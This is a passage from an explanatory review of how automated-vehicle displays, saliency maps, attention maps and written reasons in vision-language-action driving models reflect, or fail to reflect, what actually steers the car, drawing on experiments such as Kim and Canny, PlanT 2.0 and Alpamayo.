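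People who saw fading paths agreed less that they understood the system (p = 0.006), and their SART understanding score was 13.05, compared with 13.87 for solid paths (p = 0.042). This may be because fading hides the far end of the path, where people look to see which way a car will turn.

Colley and colleagues write in the abstract that "color conveys uncertainty best", but their experiment doesn't show this. Colour had no significant effect on any rating by itself. It affected ratings only in combination with transparency or shape, for instance by lowering the rated demand of the scene when the path was solid. They conclude from the experiment that no visualization was clearly best. They chose colour for their next experiment because earlier work had used it, and dropped transparency because understanding was lower with it. They also write that the result for transparency agrees with previous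 work, although in the sorting study they cite, transparency was one of the best properties.

The experiment could hardly have shown which design conveys uncertainty best, because no question tested whether participants could read the uncertainty. Each simulated path ran through the same colours whether or not the car ahead was likely to do something unexpected. Participants could learn from the red only that the far end of a path is less certain than the near end. A better test would make the predictions for some cars less certain than for others and ask participants to identify those cars.

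### Raw segmentation as a sign of doubt

The Ulm researchers argue that the visible errors of raw segmentation are themselves a sign of uncertainty. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A face or a bar shows that the vehicle is uncertain but not about what.
2. Raw segmentation shows the network's current output for every object.
3. Where the network is uncertain, its output is missing, wrong or changes from one moment to the next.
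4. The occupant can see the same objects and compare.
5. The occupant can therefore tell what the vehicle is uncertain about, and adjust their trust.

The first premise is true, as the light strip showed, but the second depends on the software. Jansen and colleagues processed each frame of video separately, while a real vehicle usually combines several sensors and tracks objects over time. Its planner may therefore track a pedestrian steadily and correctly even when the pedestrian's colour flickers on the screen. Manufacturers also have a reason to smooth the display, since few want to show customers their cars' mistakes.

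The third premise is the weakest. Jansen and colleagues say that their display encodes uncertainty over time, through flicker. In an invented example, assume that the network has to choose between "pedestrian" and "background", and colours an object red if its pedestrian score is above 0.5:

| In the street | Pedestrian score in five frames | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Woman at the kerb | 0.96, 0.97, 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | steady red |
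| Man behind a hedge | 0.56, 0.58, 0.55, 0.57, 0.56 | steady red |
| Child between parked cars | 0.52, 0.47, 0.53, 0.48, 0.51 | flickering red |
| Marker post | 0.91, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.92 | steady red |
| Man in a dark coat | 0.03, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 | no colour |

Flicker is a poor guide to how uncertain the network is, because it shows how often a score crosses the 0.5 threshold. The network is about as uncertain of the man behind the hedge as of the child, but only the child flickers, because only her score keeps crossing 0.5. The man looks as certain as the woman at the kerb. The network is wrong about both the post and the man in the dark coat, but its confidence is high and neither flickers. Flicker can also come from the camera. Jansen and colleagues mention reflections in the windscreen, shaking hands and changing focus as possible causes of errors in their videos.

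Occupants may not take flicker as a sign of doubt. One of Jansen and colleagues' participants wrote that the flicker made it "tough to understand what is what" and asked for a version without it. The researchers argue that blurring or fading uncertain objects would have caused even more flicker. That is probably true if the graphic changes with every frame, but a display could average the confidence over half a second and fade objects gradually, though this would add some delay.

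The fourth premise fails for objects that neither the vehicle nor the occupant has seen. If the display leaves a man in a dark coat uncoloured, this warns only an occupant who has already noticed him and so needs the warning less. If the display instead shows a red patch in a dark doorway, the driver has to look again to find out whether it is a false detection or a person they overlooked. That second look may be useful, but the detection prompts it, so any display that marks the doorway would have the same effect.

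Unlike a bar or symbol showing overall uncertainty, a display of raw segmentation lets an attentive occupant catch mistakes about things in plain view, such as a post coloured as a pedestrian.

### Mistakes in people's own videos

Jansen and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments on how people react to such mistakes. In one, 76 people in the United States watched the film of central Ulm from the 2022 experiment twice, once plain and once with the detected objects, predictions and planned path shown.

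For the other, the researchers built a website and asked 22 people, mostly students, to upload a video of traffic that they thought an automated vehicle would find difficult. The site ran two freely available networks on each video, one for segmentation and one for pedestrians' intentions to cross. Each person then rated their own video with and without the resulting graphics. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference between the two versions:

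| Average rating | Ulm film, plain | Ulm film, graphics | Own video, plain | Own video, graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (SART) | 20.55 | 22.49 | 16.36 | 20.32* |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.07 | 3.22 | 3.11 | 3.09 |
| Mental effort (1–20) | 9.54 | 12.03* | 11.82 | 13.14 |
| Visual clutter | 1.95 | 3.99* | 1.27 | 2.18* |
| Recognition of pedestrians (1–7) | 5.01 | 4.83 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
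| Recognition of signposts (1–7) | 5.04 | 5.00 | 5.14 | 3.68* |
| Steering (1–7) | 5.47 | 5.59 | 5.23 | 5.73* |

Jansen and colleagues present the Ulm film as a successful replication of the 2022 results because 16 of 20 ratings showed the same tendency. But 13 of those 16 differences were not significant. The replication also used only the plain version and the one that showed everything, so it could not test whether showing the planned path by itself lowers trust.

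Participants did spot mistakes when commenting on their own videos. The software coloured construction posts, pictures of people on a passing bus and people in a shop window as pedestrians, and rubbish containers as cars. It missed some cars directly in front of the camera and predicted that people walking along the pavement would cross. One participant called the number of false pedestrians "shocking", and another thought there might have been a crash if a car coming from the right had not stopped.

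Yet average trust hardly changed. Jansen and colleagues suggest that people's trust already matched the system's ability. Nobody measured that ability, however, and 3.1 out of 5 seems high for software that might have caused a crash. People may instead have judged the car by its driving, which looked smooth because a human was driving. This explanation is also incomplete, since people on foot filmed about a third of the videos. Ratings of the car's steering still rose when the graphics appeared, so people seem to have rated some things by general impression.

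More encouragingly, several participants complained that the software had missed signposts, and the average rating for recognising them fell by about one and a half points. People can evidently lower their opinion of one ability without losing trust in the whole car, which is the specificity that Lee and See describe. The same adjustment for pedestrians would be more useful to a supervising driver, but the average rating for recognising them did not change.

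The videos show which situations people expect to be difficult, though convenience probably influenced their choices. Most contained pedestrians or cyclists, and many showed junctions. All but one were filmed in daylight and all but one in normal weather, although darkness and bad weather are among the hardest conditions for cameras. Some people uploaded an ordinary motorway drive, apparently to see what the software would do with it.

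These were also good conditions for catching mistakes, because the participants knew the scenes, had no car to supervise and could compare the coloured version with a plain one. They saw the graphics only once, a limitation that Jansen and colleagues addressed in their three-day study. Even in these conditions, one participant reported that the flashing was distracting and made them notice some cars and pedestrians a little later. For a driver in real traffic, that delay could matter more than anything the colours show about the network.

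## What saliency maps show and whether they help

When a display colours a woman at the kerb red, the occupant can see that the network has detected her. If the car then slows down, the colour doesn't show whether she is the reason. The car may be slowing for a van behind her or for a crossing. A saliency map addresses this question by marking the regions of the image that most influenced one of the network's outputs, such as the steering angle or the planned speed.

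A detection display and a saliency map can differ on the same object. A man walking away from the road can have an accurate detection box but no saliency, because the car would drive the same way without him. An end-to-end model can brake for a child without labelling her as a child, and a saliency map could mark her even though the software has no detection to draw. If the map doesn't mark her, the network may have missed her, or it may have registered her without changing its planned course.

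The "saliency mapping" that Brandt and colleagues tested was really a detection display, so its failure to improve understanding is no evidence against saliency maps.

### Gradients, Grad-CAM and attention

The simplest saliency map comes from the network's gradients. If y is the steering angle and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the saliency of that pixel is

Sᵢ = |∂y / ∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the angle changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Software can calculate this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses. But the map covers only slight changes. Suppose a network is already braking as hard as it can for a red traffic light. Dimming the light a little changes nothing, so the gradient there is close to zero, although the car would drive on if the light were gone.

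Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

wₖ = average of ∂y / ∂Aₖ over all positions

saliency at position p = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p))

where Aₖ(p) is the response of feature map k at position p. Say one feature map responds to lane markings and has a weight of 2, and another responds to shadows and has a weight of −1. At the centre line, where the responses are 0.8 and 0.1, the sum is 1.5. At a shadow, where they are 0.1 and 0.9, it is −0.7, which the formula replaces with zero.

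Removing negative values from the map makes sense for recognising objects, where a negative value is evidence against the class. It is awkward for steering. If positive angles mean left, the map hides a shadow that shifts the steering angle to the right. A designer would need a separate map for each direction.

Some networks score every location in the image, use softmax to turn the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and multiply the information from each location by its weight before passing it on. An attention map displays these weights, which the network has already calculated, so it needs almost no extra computing. However, a large weight shows only that a lot of information from that location reached the next stage, which may not use it.

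### Masking a bush and a centre line

A more direct way to measure influence is to remove a region R from the picture x, run the network f again and compare the outputs:

effect of R = |f(x) − f(x without R)|

In this invented example, a network steers 6.0 degrees to the left on a bend:

| Region masked | Share of attention | Steering angle after masking | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush beside the road | 35% | 5.9° | 0.1° |
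| Centre line | 25% | 2.4° | 3.6° |
| Guardrail | 10% | 5.7° | 0.3° |
| Edge line | 10% | 5.6° | 0.4° |
| Guardrail and edge line together | 20% | 3.1° | 2.9° |

The bush gets the most attention but has almost no effect on the steering angle, while masking the centre line reduces the angle by more than half. An attention map would colour the bush more strongly than the line the network is following.

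The last three rows show a weakness of masking one region at a time. The guardrail and the edge line both follow the bend, so the network needs only one of them. Similarly, if two pedestrians were crossing side by side and the software masked either one, the car would still stop for the other, so neither would appear to matter in the test.

The filling also affects the result. The network was probably never trained on pictures with a black patch in the middle of the road, so it may steer differently because of the patch rather than because the line is gone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast scans, notes that filling regions with a fixed value can distort such tests, and that this led researchers to use fillings closer to the network's training pictures.

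### Kim and Canny's causal filter

Kim and Canny (2017) introduced attention filtering by masking to driving research in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They wanted passengers, insurers, police and developers to be able to see what triggered a car's behaviour.

Their network reduces a camera picture of 80 by 160 pixels to a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each described by 64 numbers. A second part of the network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, gives each of the 200 cells an attention weight and multiplies the cell's numbers by that weight. It then predicts how sharply the car should turn. Enlarging the grid of weights eightfold and blurring it produces a heat map that fits over the picture.

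Kim and Canny did not take this heat map as the explanation. They argued that attention has to pass on anything that might matter, much as a person's peripheral vision picks up that something is there before the eyes turn to it. Their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, for example. So they added a filter:

1. The software scatters 500 random points over the picture, with more of them where attention is high.
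2. A clustering algorithm groups the points into "blobs", also using their positions in neighbouring frames, and draws an outline around each blob.
3. The software sets every pixel inside one outline to zero and runs the network again.
4. If this has an effect, the blob stays on the map. If not, the software removes it.
5. The software repeats the test for each of the other blobs.

The study used about 16 hours of driving video, mostly from motorways in clear daylight. On the two datasets with reported filter results, 62% and 58% of the regions highlighted in the network's attention maps had no effect on its output. Without the filter, the maps would have been misleading for more than half of those regions.

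The attention mechanism did not make the steering worse. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average steering error on unseen video was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on how widely a setting spread the attention, and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it. The results on the other two datasets were also close. But the error on Comma.ai's training video was only about half a degree, so these maps explain a network that had partly memorised its training roads.

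The paper is unclear about what counts as an effect. The introduction says that the filter keeps blobs that change the network's output, while the methods section says that it measures how much worse the prediction gets. These criteria give different results when a shadow makes the network steer wrongly, because masking the shadow changes the output but improves the prediction. A filter that measures only loss of accuracy would delete the shadow from the map, even though an engineer would very much want to see it.

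Kim and Canny call the discarded blobs "spurious", a term that can also mislead. They mean regions that attract the network's attention but don't influence its output. Engineers more often use "spurious" for a cue the network relies on but shouldn't, such as a roadside wall that happened to stand before every left bend in the training data. The filter removes only regions without influence, so it should keep a cue like the wall.

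Kim and Canny conclude from their own examples that the network attends to lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead. Nobody outside the research team looked at the maps, so the claim that such maps suit passengers remained untested.

### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this dependence. In one, they replaced the trained network's settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the map after each step. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that explains the network's decisions should change a lot in both tests.

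When the network's later layers were randomized, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did. This variant lets only positive gradients through and produces crisp outlines. Its maps kept tracing the edges of the object in the picture, so they were closer to edge drawings than to explanations. People who judge maps by eye may well prefer them because the outlines are so neat.

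Some similarity is expected, because even a random network responds to edges and a picture contains a limited number of them. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a map can change whenever the network changes and still mark the wrong regions.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also summarises a harsher test by Hooker and colleagues. They removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network on the altered pictures and measured how much accuracy it lost. Accuracy should have dropped sharply if a method had found the important pixels, but several methods did about as well as a random ranking. Other researchers have shown that changes too small for a person to see can alter a picture's saliency map.

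### The dispute over attention

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention maps can also fail to explain a network's answer, even though the network uses the weights to compute it. They studied networks that classify text and found that the words with the largest weights were often not the words with the largest gradients, or the ones whose removal changed the answer most. They also searched for alternative weights for the same text, and often found very different ones that led to nearly the same answer. They argued that if a network would give the same answer while attending to other words, its attention to these words doesn't explain the answer.

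Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights one text at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged, although a network learns all its parts together. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to produce different attention weights, and found this harder. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. But they too found tasks on which a network did about as well with equal weights for every word, so attention could hardly explain anything there.

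An attention map can show an occupant which parts of the street the network took most information from. Occupants are probably more likely to ask whether the car would have braked without the pedestrian, and answering that requires a masking test.

### Recent tests on driving models

Many developers of driving models still judge attention by whether it falls on sensible objects. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) divides the total attention inside object boxes by the area of the boxes and treats a higher figure as better grounding. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures how far saliency maps overlap with the boxes of high-risk objects. These measures show how plausible a map looks to people, which *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) treats separately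 from faithfulness. If a model drives badly because it ignores pedestrians, a faithful map should highlight no pedestrians, but it would score poorly on plausibility.

The most thorough test of faithfulness in driving is by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*. They used PlanT 2.0, a planner whose input is a map and a list of surrounding objects rather than a camera picture. This makes masking clean, because the software can delete one car from the list without leaving a black patch. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and calculated its relevance:

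R = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift of the path / 1.5 m)

An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. If removing a van raises the planned speed by 3 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is 1.5, so the van is relevant.

The two divisors come from an oddity in the planner, whose plan changes when the same objects are listed in a different order. These changes exceeded 2.0 m/s or 1.5 metres in only 1% of cases, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ignored any change below those thresholds. This is cautious but rather coarse, since a pedestrian who makes the car slow down by 5 km/h counts as irrelevant.

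They then ranked the objects by attention and marked those above the first sharp drop in the ranking. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of attention weights each, so they tried three ways of combining them: using only the last layer, adding everything up, and multiplying the layers to follow how attention spreads through the network. The last layer alone, which researchers often use, did worst throughout. Adding everything up found the most relevant objects, with these results:

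| Road (lanes per direction) | Relevant objects found, when there was one | Relevant objects found, when there were two | Marked objects that were relevant, when attention marked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

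The last column uses a stricter definition of a sharp drop than the other two, so no single setting achieves all of these figures. When two objects mattered, attention typically marked one of them. On straight roads, about three in four of the objects it marked had no effect above the noise. Some of these were probably in scenes where no object was relevant, so any mark was a false alarm.

Attention tended to focus on the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this is because the planner learned to imitate a rule-based driver, which sets its speed by the vehicle in front. In one of their intersection scenes, attention is focused on a car ahead that is already leaving the intersection and not on another that is crossing the planned path, although the planner does react to the crossing car. A supervising driver looking at such a display could reasonably think that their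 own car was about to hit the crossing car.

The original PlanT paper had reported better results in 2022. It tested whether a rule-based driver could avoid collisions while reacting only to the object PlanT attended to most. Success on this test shows that the object was worth watching, but not that PlanT's own plan depended on it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *VLG-Drive*, whose planner reads a grid of 1,530 cells covering three camera pictures. Replacing the 5% of cells that received the most attention with an average cell moved the planned path by 0.717 metres, compared with 0.066 metres for randomly chosen cells and 0.0009 metres for the cells with the least attention. Attention also followed the route. When the command was to turn left, 36.9% of the attention went to the front-left camera and 23.6% to the front-right one, and the balance reversed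 in right turns.

The two findings are compatible. Zhang and her co-authors replaced about 77 cells at once, and showing that a large group matters more than a random one is easier than showing that each marked object matters. Their test also covered only 12 scenes, and replacing a cell is not quite the same as removing a place in the street, because the networks that produce the cells have already mixed in information from elsewhere in the picture. Still, the result is good evidence that this planner's attention is far from arbitrary.

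Another way to test attention is to change the attention weights. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes two methods. One blocks selected attention links to see whether the model needs them, and the other strengthens attention to a chosen vehicle to see how the planned path changes.

All of these maps leave out any input that isn't in the picture. Many recent driving models also take in text, and *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) measured how one of them, OmniDrive, divided its attention. When the model was detecting objects, about 16% went to the pictures and 6–7% to the text supplied beforehand. When it was planning, about 4% went to the pictures and about 24% to the text. The usual doubts about attention shares apply here, but the paper also used a causal probe and concludes that such models rely heavily on text when they plan. A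 heat map usually gives its hottest colour to the highest value in the picture, so it would look just as vivid with 4% of the attention as with 90%, and an occupant could not tell that the plan was based mostly on other input.

### What people learned from the maps

Most experiments with people have used everyday photographs. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) compared the maps of two detectors, one much more accurate than the other, for 242 objects that both had detected correctly. Thirty-two online workers judged which map in a pair was better, with five answers per object. They preferred the map from the more accurate detector in 50.2% of cases and the other in 27.4%. So the maps carried some information about which detector was better. But the workers were asked to judge the maps, not the detectors, and may have preferred maps that covered the object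 more neatly.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, gave 166 graduates in computing or communications technology the harder task of estimating an image classifier's accuracy from its saliency maps. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, another saw Guided Backpropagation maps, and the third saw maps from LIME, a method that alters parts of the picture and measures how the output changes.

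Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. The Grad-CAM group was best at judging the classifier, but Guided Backpropagation got the best scores on mathematical measures of map quality. Guided Backpropagation had also kept drawing outlines of objects when the network's later layers were random, so the measures gave the best scores to maps that were less useful to people and less faithful in Adebayo's tests. Every group saw maps, so the experiment can't show that even Grad-CAM was better than no map.

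Earlier studies, as summarised by Kares and colleagues, are also inconclusive about whether saliency maps help. In one, Grad-CAM helped people predict the output of one of three classifiers. In another, people with Grad-CAM did better than chance. A broader review of explanations found a gain in trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with no explanation or a random one.

There is much less evidence from driving. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) report in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* that explanations marking whole objects are more faithful and more persuasive than pixel heat maps. Being more persuasive may not make a display better, though, because a map that persuades people of something false is worse than one they ignore.

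*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a test with occupants. The study took passengers out in real vehicles with mixed-reality displays that showed the vehicle's perception, its attention or both. The main finding favoured showing perception, which improved ratings of trust, safety, usability and situation awareness without adding mental load, even though it did not explain why the car behaved as it did. For a passenger who wants reassurance, it may be enough to know that the car has detected a cyclist.

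No experiment seems to have given drivers or passengers a saliency map and then checked whether they could predict the car's next move or notice its mistakes. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) tested a different type of explanation, based on concepts such as a stopped vehicle ahead. Its 120 participants saw videos of a real car's behaviour in three events, along with a safety driver's mistaken account of each. The study measured whether the explanations made people less inclined to accept the mistaken account and, as the title indicates, they did. The same design would work with saliency maps.

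Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability in Automated Driving* that most research on explainable AI focuses on making models' internals visible and treats the people who receive the explanations as passive and all alike.

### Engineers and riders

An engineer can do much more with a saliency map than a rider can. Suppose a network has learned to turn left at roadside walls because one stood before every left bend in its training recordings. It steers well on those roads, so testing it on similar recordings would not reveal the problem. But if the maps repeatedly highlight the wall, the engineer can mask it in a few hundred frames and check whether the steering changes. If it does, the engineer can fix the problem by adding recordings of walls on straight roads and retraining the network.

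Engineers can tolerate saliency maps that are often wrong because they only need the maps to raise a suspicion, which masking can then confirm. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) describes a real use of this kind, in which researchers adapted a steering model to Australian motorways, where traffic keeps left. They used saliency maps to check whether mirroring the earlier training pictures helped the model attend to the relevant parts of the road.

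Even for engineers, a heat map is an incomplete explanation. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) argues that it shows which features matter but not why. For example, a bright patch on a cyclist doesn't show whether the network predicts that she will turn, has misclassified her as a pedestrian or is only keeping the car at a distance from her.

A rider sees each map for a fraction of a second and can't mask parts of the image or retrain the network. If the map highlights a wall, the rider can't tell whether the network is dangerously relying on it or the highlight is one of the harmless blobs that made up around 60% of Kim and Canny's unfiltered maps. Omeiza and colleagues say techniques for making models interpretable mostly serve developers, and they don't expect laypeople to understand the results easily or quickly.

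A saliency map might help a supervising driver if it drew their eyes to a hazard. Rakotonirainy and colleagues point out that an explanation involving a pedestrian is redundant if the driver has already seen her, but can be critical for safety if not. However, the attention in PlanT 2.0 tended to mark the car straight ahead, the object a driver is least likely to have missed. If the software produces detections, showing those is a simpler way to point out the pedestrian.

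The case for saliency maps is stronger with end-to-end models that produce no detections, because a map may be the only picture available of what affected the steering. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, already shows occupants a view of its model's inference. A saliency map would need a filter like Kim and Canny's, which would have to rerun the network for every marked region while the car is moving.

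Software can also use saliency maps. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) fed them to a program that predicts when a driving model is about to fail. In preliminary results, the program did better than an earlier failure-prediction method. An occupant would then need to see only the warning, not the saliency map.

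## Whether the display reflects what steers the vehicle

Masking a region of a camera image that a saliency map highlights can show whether that region affected the steering. The same question applies to the boxes, colours and messages on an ordinary display. A display is faithful if the software that chooses the path uses the information shown on the screen. A display can be accurate without being faithful, for example when a box correctly marks a cyclist but comes from a program that has no part in the driving.

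### Four sources for a box around a cyclist

In a modular vehicle, the planner receives a list of detected objects, and the display can draw from the same list. When it does, the planner has received the position of any cyclist shown on the screen, though it may still plan badly around her.

End-to-end models vary in how closely the objects on the screen are tied to the planned path. *OpenDriveVLA* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns camera images into tokens, which are lists of numbers. Each detected road user has a token, and other tokens describe the map and the whole scene. A language model computes the path from all of them. A box based on a cyclist's token would therefore show something that the language model received. But the scene token can also carry information about things that have no box.

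Other models detect objects in a side branch that shares the network's earlier layers with the planner but produces its own output. Engineers call the branch's results auxiliary outputs, and add them mainly because learning to detect objects improves the shared layers. *ORION*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, uses one part of its network to detect objects and predict their movements, and another to summarise the scene for a language model. The language model condenses its results into a single planning token, from which a further network generates the path. The two parts exchange information early, but the boxes marking detected objects don't go to the planner.

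A car doesn't need these branches to drive. The model in *AlignDrive* (2026) makes its auxiliary predictions, such as the car's current state, only during training. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) keeps an object detector to train the shared layers but drops the other auxiliary tasks because they slowed the software without clearly improving the driving. A manufacturer that wants to show detected objects on the screen has to keep a detection branch running or add a separate network for it.

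| Source of the box | What an occupant can infer from it |
|---|---|
| The planner's list of objects | The planner had the cyclist's position |
| Object tokens that feed the path | Information about her reached the path computation |
| An auxiliary output | The shared layers contained information about her, which the planner may not have used |
| A separate network | Some program on board detected her |

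In *AutoMoT*, which presents their own model, Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe an automated-driving screen that shows a stop sign while the traffic light is green. The occupant can't tell from the sign on the screen whether the car is about to stop.

### The screen shows a cyclist but the path ignores her

Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end model is 20 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 30 km/h, so it will reach her in 2.4 seconds. The screen shows a box around her, but the planned path would be the same if she weren't there, and it passes 30 centimetres from her handlebars. The supervising driver sees the box, assumes the car will move over, and waits.

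Suppose the display shows a box around an object, but the car doesn't brake for it. If the box came from an auxiliary output of the driving model, the shared layers probably held the information and the planner failed to use it. If it came from a separate network, the information may never have reached the driving model. The driver has to brake in either case, but an engineer needs to know where the box came from.

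Showing the planned path would help, because the path is the driving model's own output even if the boxes around detected objects come from another system. A driver who might wait after seeing only a box around a cyclist has a reason to brake if the display also shows the path passing very close to the cyclist.

A planned path can be correct even if it doesn't change in response to a cyclist. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts visible objects into three groups. An object is active if the car would behave differently without it. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing. Anything else is a distractor, such as a parked car well away from the route. Deleting a dormant cyclist from the camera images would not change the path even in a well-designed car. To test whether the model responds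 to her, an engineer has to move her into the lane and see whether the path changes.

### The screen shows nothing but the car brakes correctly

Suppose a ladder is lying across the lane. The display's object detector has no class for ladders, so the screen shows an empty road. The driving model brakes anyway, because it learned from recordings of people braking for many kinds of obstacles. A supervising driver who trusts the screen more than the braking may press the accelerator and override a correct decision. A passenger may conclude that the car brakes for no reason.

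*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) argues that when an auxiliary output fails, the shared layers may lack the necessary information, in which case the planner lacks it too. But the failure is only a hint of this. If a car stops before a ladder on the road that its display fails to identify, the shared layers may have contained enough information to brake for an obstacle but not enough to name it. The stop doesn't prove that the model responded to the ladder either, since it might have braked for a bend or a slowing car. An engineer could test this by removing the ladder from the images and checking whether the car still brakes.

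In a modular car, the same empty screen would more likely mean that the planner had the object and the display left it out.

### How Alpamayo writes a reason and a path

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and text and produce both a path and text, including a reason for what they are about to do. Much of the recent testing concerns NVIDIA's Alpamayo family. On its web page *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation*, the company says that the model "explains its decisions to enable transparency and safety auditing". For example, it may write that the car should move slightly left to keep clear of construction cones.

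*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an early version, describes how the model works:

1. The software turns the camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens.
2. A language model reads them and writes a short reason, one piece of text at a time.
3. A second network, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of values for acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second.
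4. A formula for the car's motion turns these values into a path.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert can access the language model's stored results for the images, the past motion and the written reason. The images can therefore affect the path even if the written reason doesn't mention what they show. NVIDIA similarly describes the newer Alpamayo 2 Super as having an action expert that converts the model's "internal representation" into a path.

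Writing reasons does seem to improve the driving. In difficult scenes, the path error was about 12% lower than for a version that NVIDIA trained only on paths. But Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. In its strictest form, their definition of faithfulness requires that

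P(path | reason, images) = P(path | reason)

so that the images affect the path only through the reason. A car could hardly drive this way, because the words "keep to the lane" don't contain the lane's coordinates. A more practical requirement is that changing the reason should change the path in a corresponding way.

### Rewarding agreement

NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate recorded drives with reasons attached, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. One reward came from another AI model that graded the reasons. Another was for agreement between the reason and the path, which software checked by converting the path into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate" and comparing them with the behaviour described in the reason. This reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise.

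| Training of a small version | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Agreement of reason and path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With reward for reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only the reasons made them better as text, but they matched the car's movements less often. An occupant reading them on a screen would probably still have found them more convincing.

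The agreement reward fixed this, but agreement doesn't show that the reason affected the path. If the images show a red light, the language model may write "stop for the red light" while the action expert calculates the stop from the same images. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model that is faithful in their strict sense must also be consistent, but the reverse doesn't hold. They also compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples and found that the path often improved when the reason stayed much the same or got worse.

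### Changing the reasons

*More Than Meets the Eye?* tested the link by training models with and without reasons, and proposes that reasoning and planning are largely decoupled. However, a model that can learn to drive without reasons might still use them when it has them. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore edited the reasons of four finished models and let each model compute a new path from the same images. Since any change of wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

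effect = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

where each shift is the average distance from the path that followed the model's own reason. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. They tested ORION on different recordings from those used for the other three rows:

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision in the reason changed | Cameras blanked |
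|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

ORION and AutoVLA reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 reacted more to a change in meaning. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason had hardly more effect than rewording it, so the model seems able to plan its usual path without the reason, but a wrong reason can make it deviate from that path.

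Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and driving are only weakly coupled, since even the largest effect of changing the meaning was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras leaves the car blind, so even a substantial effect can look small by comparison. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

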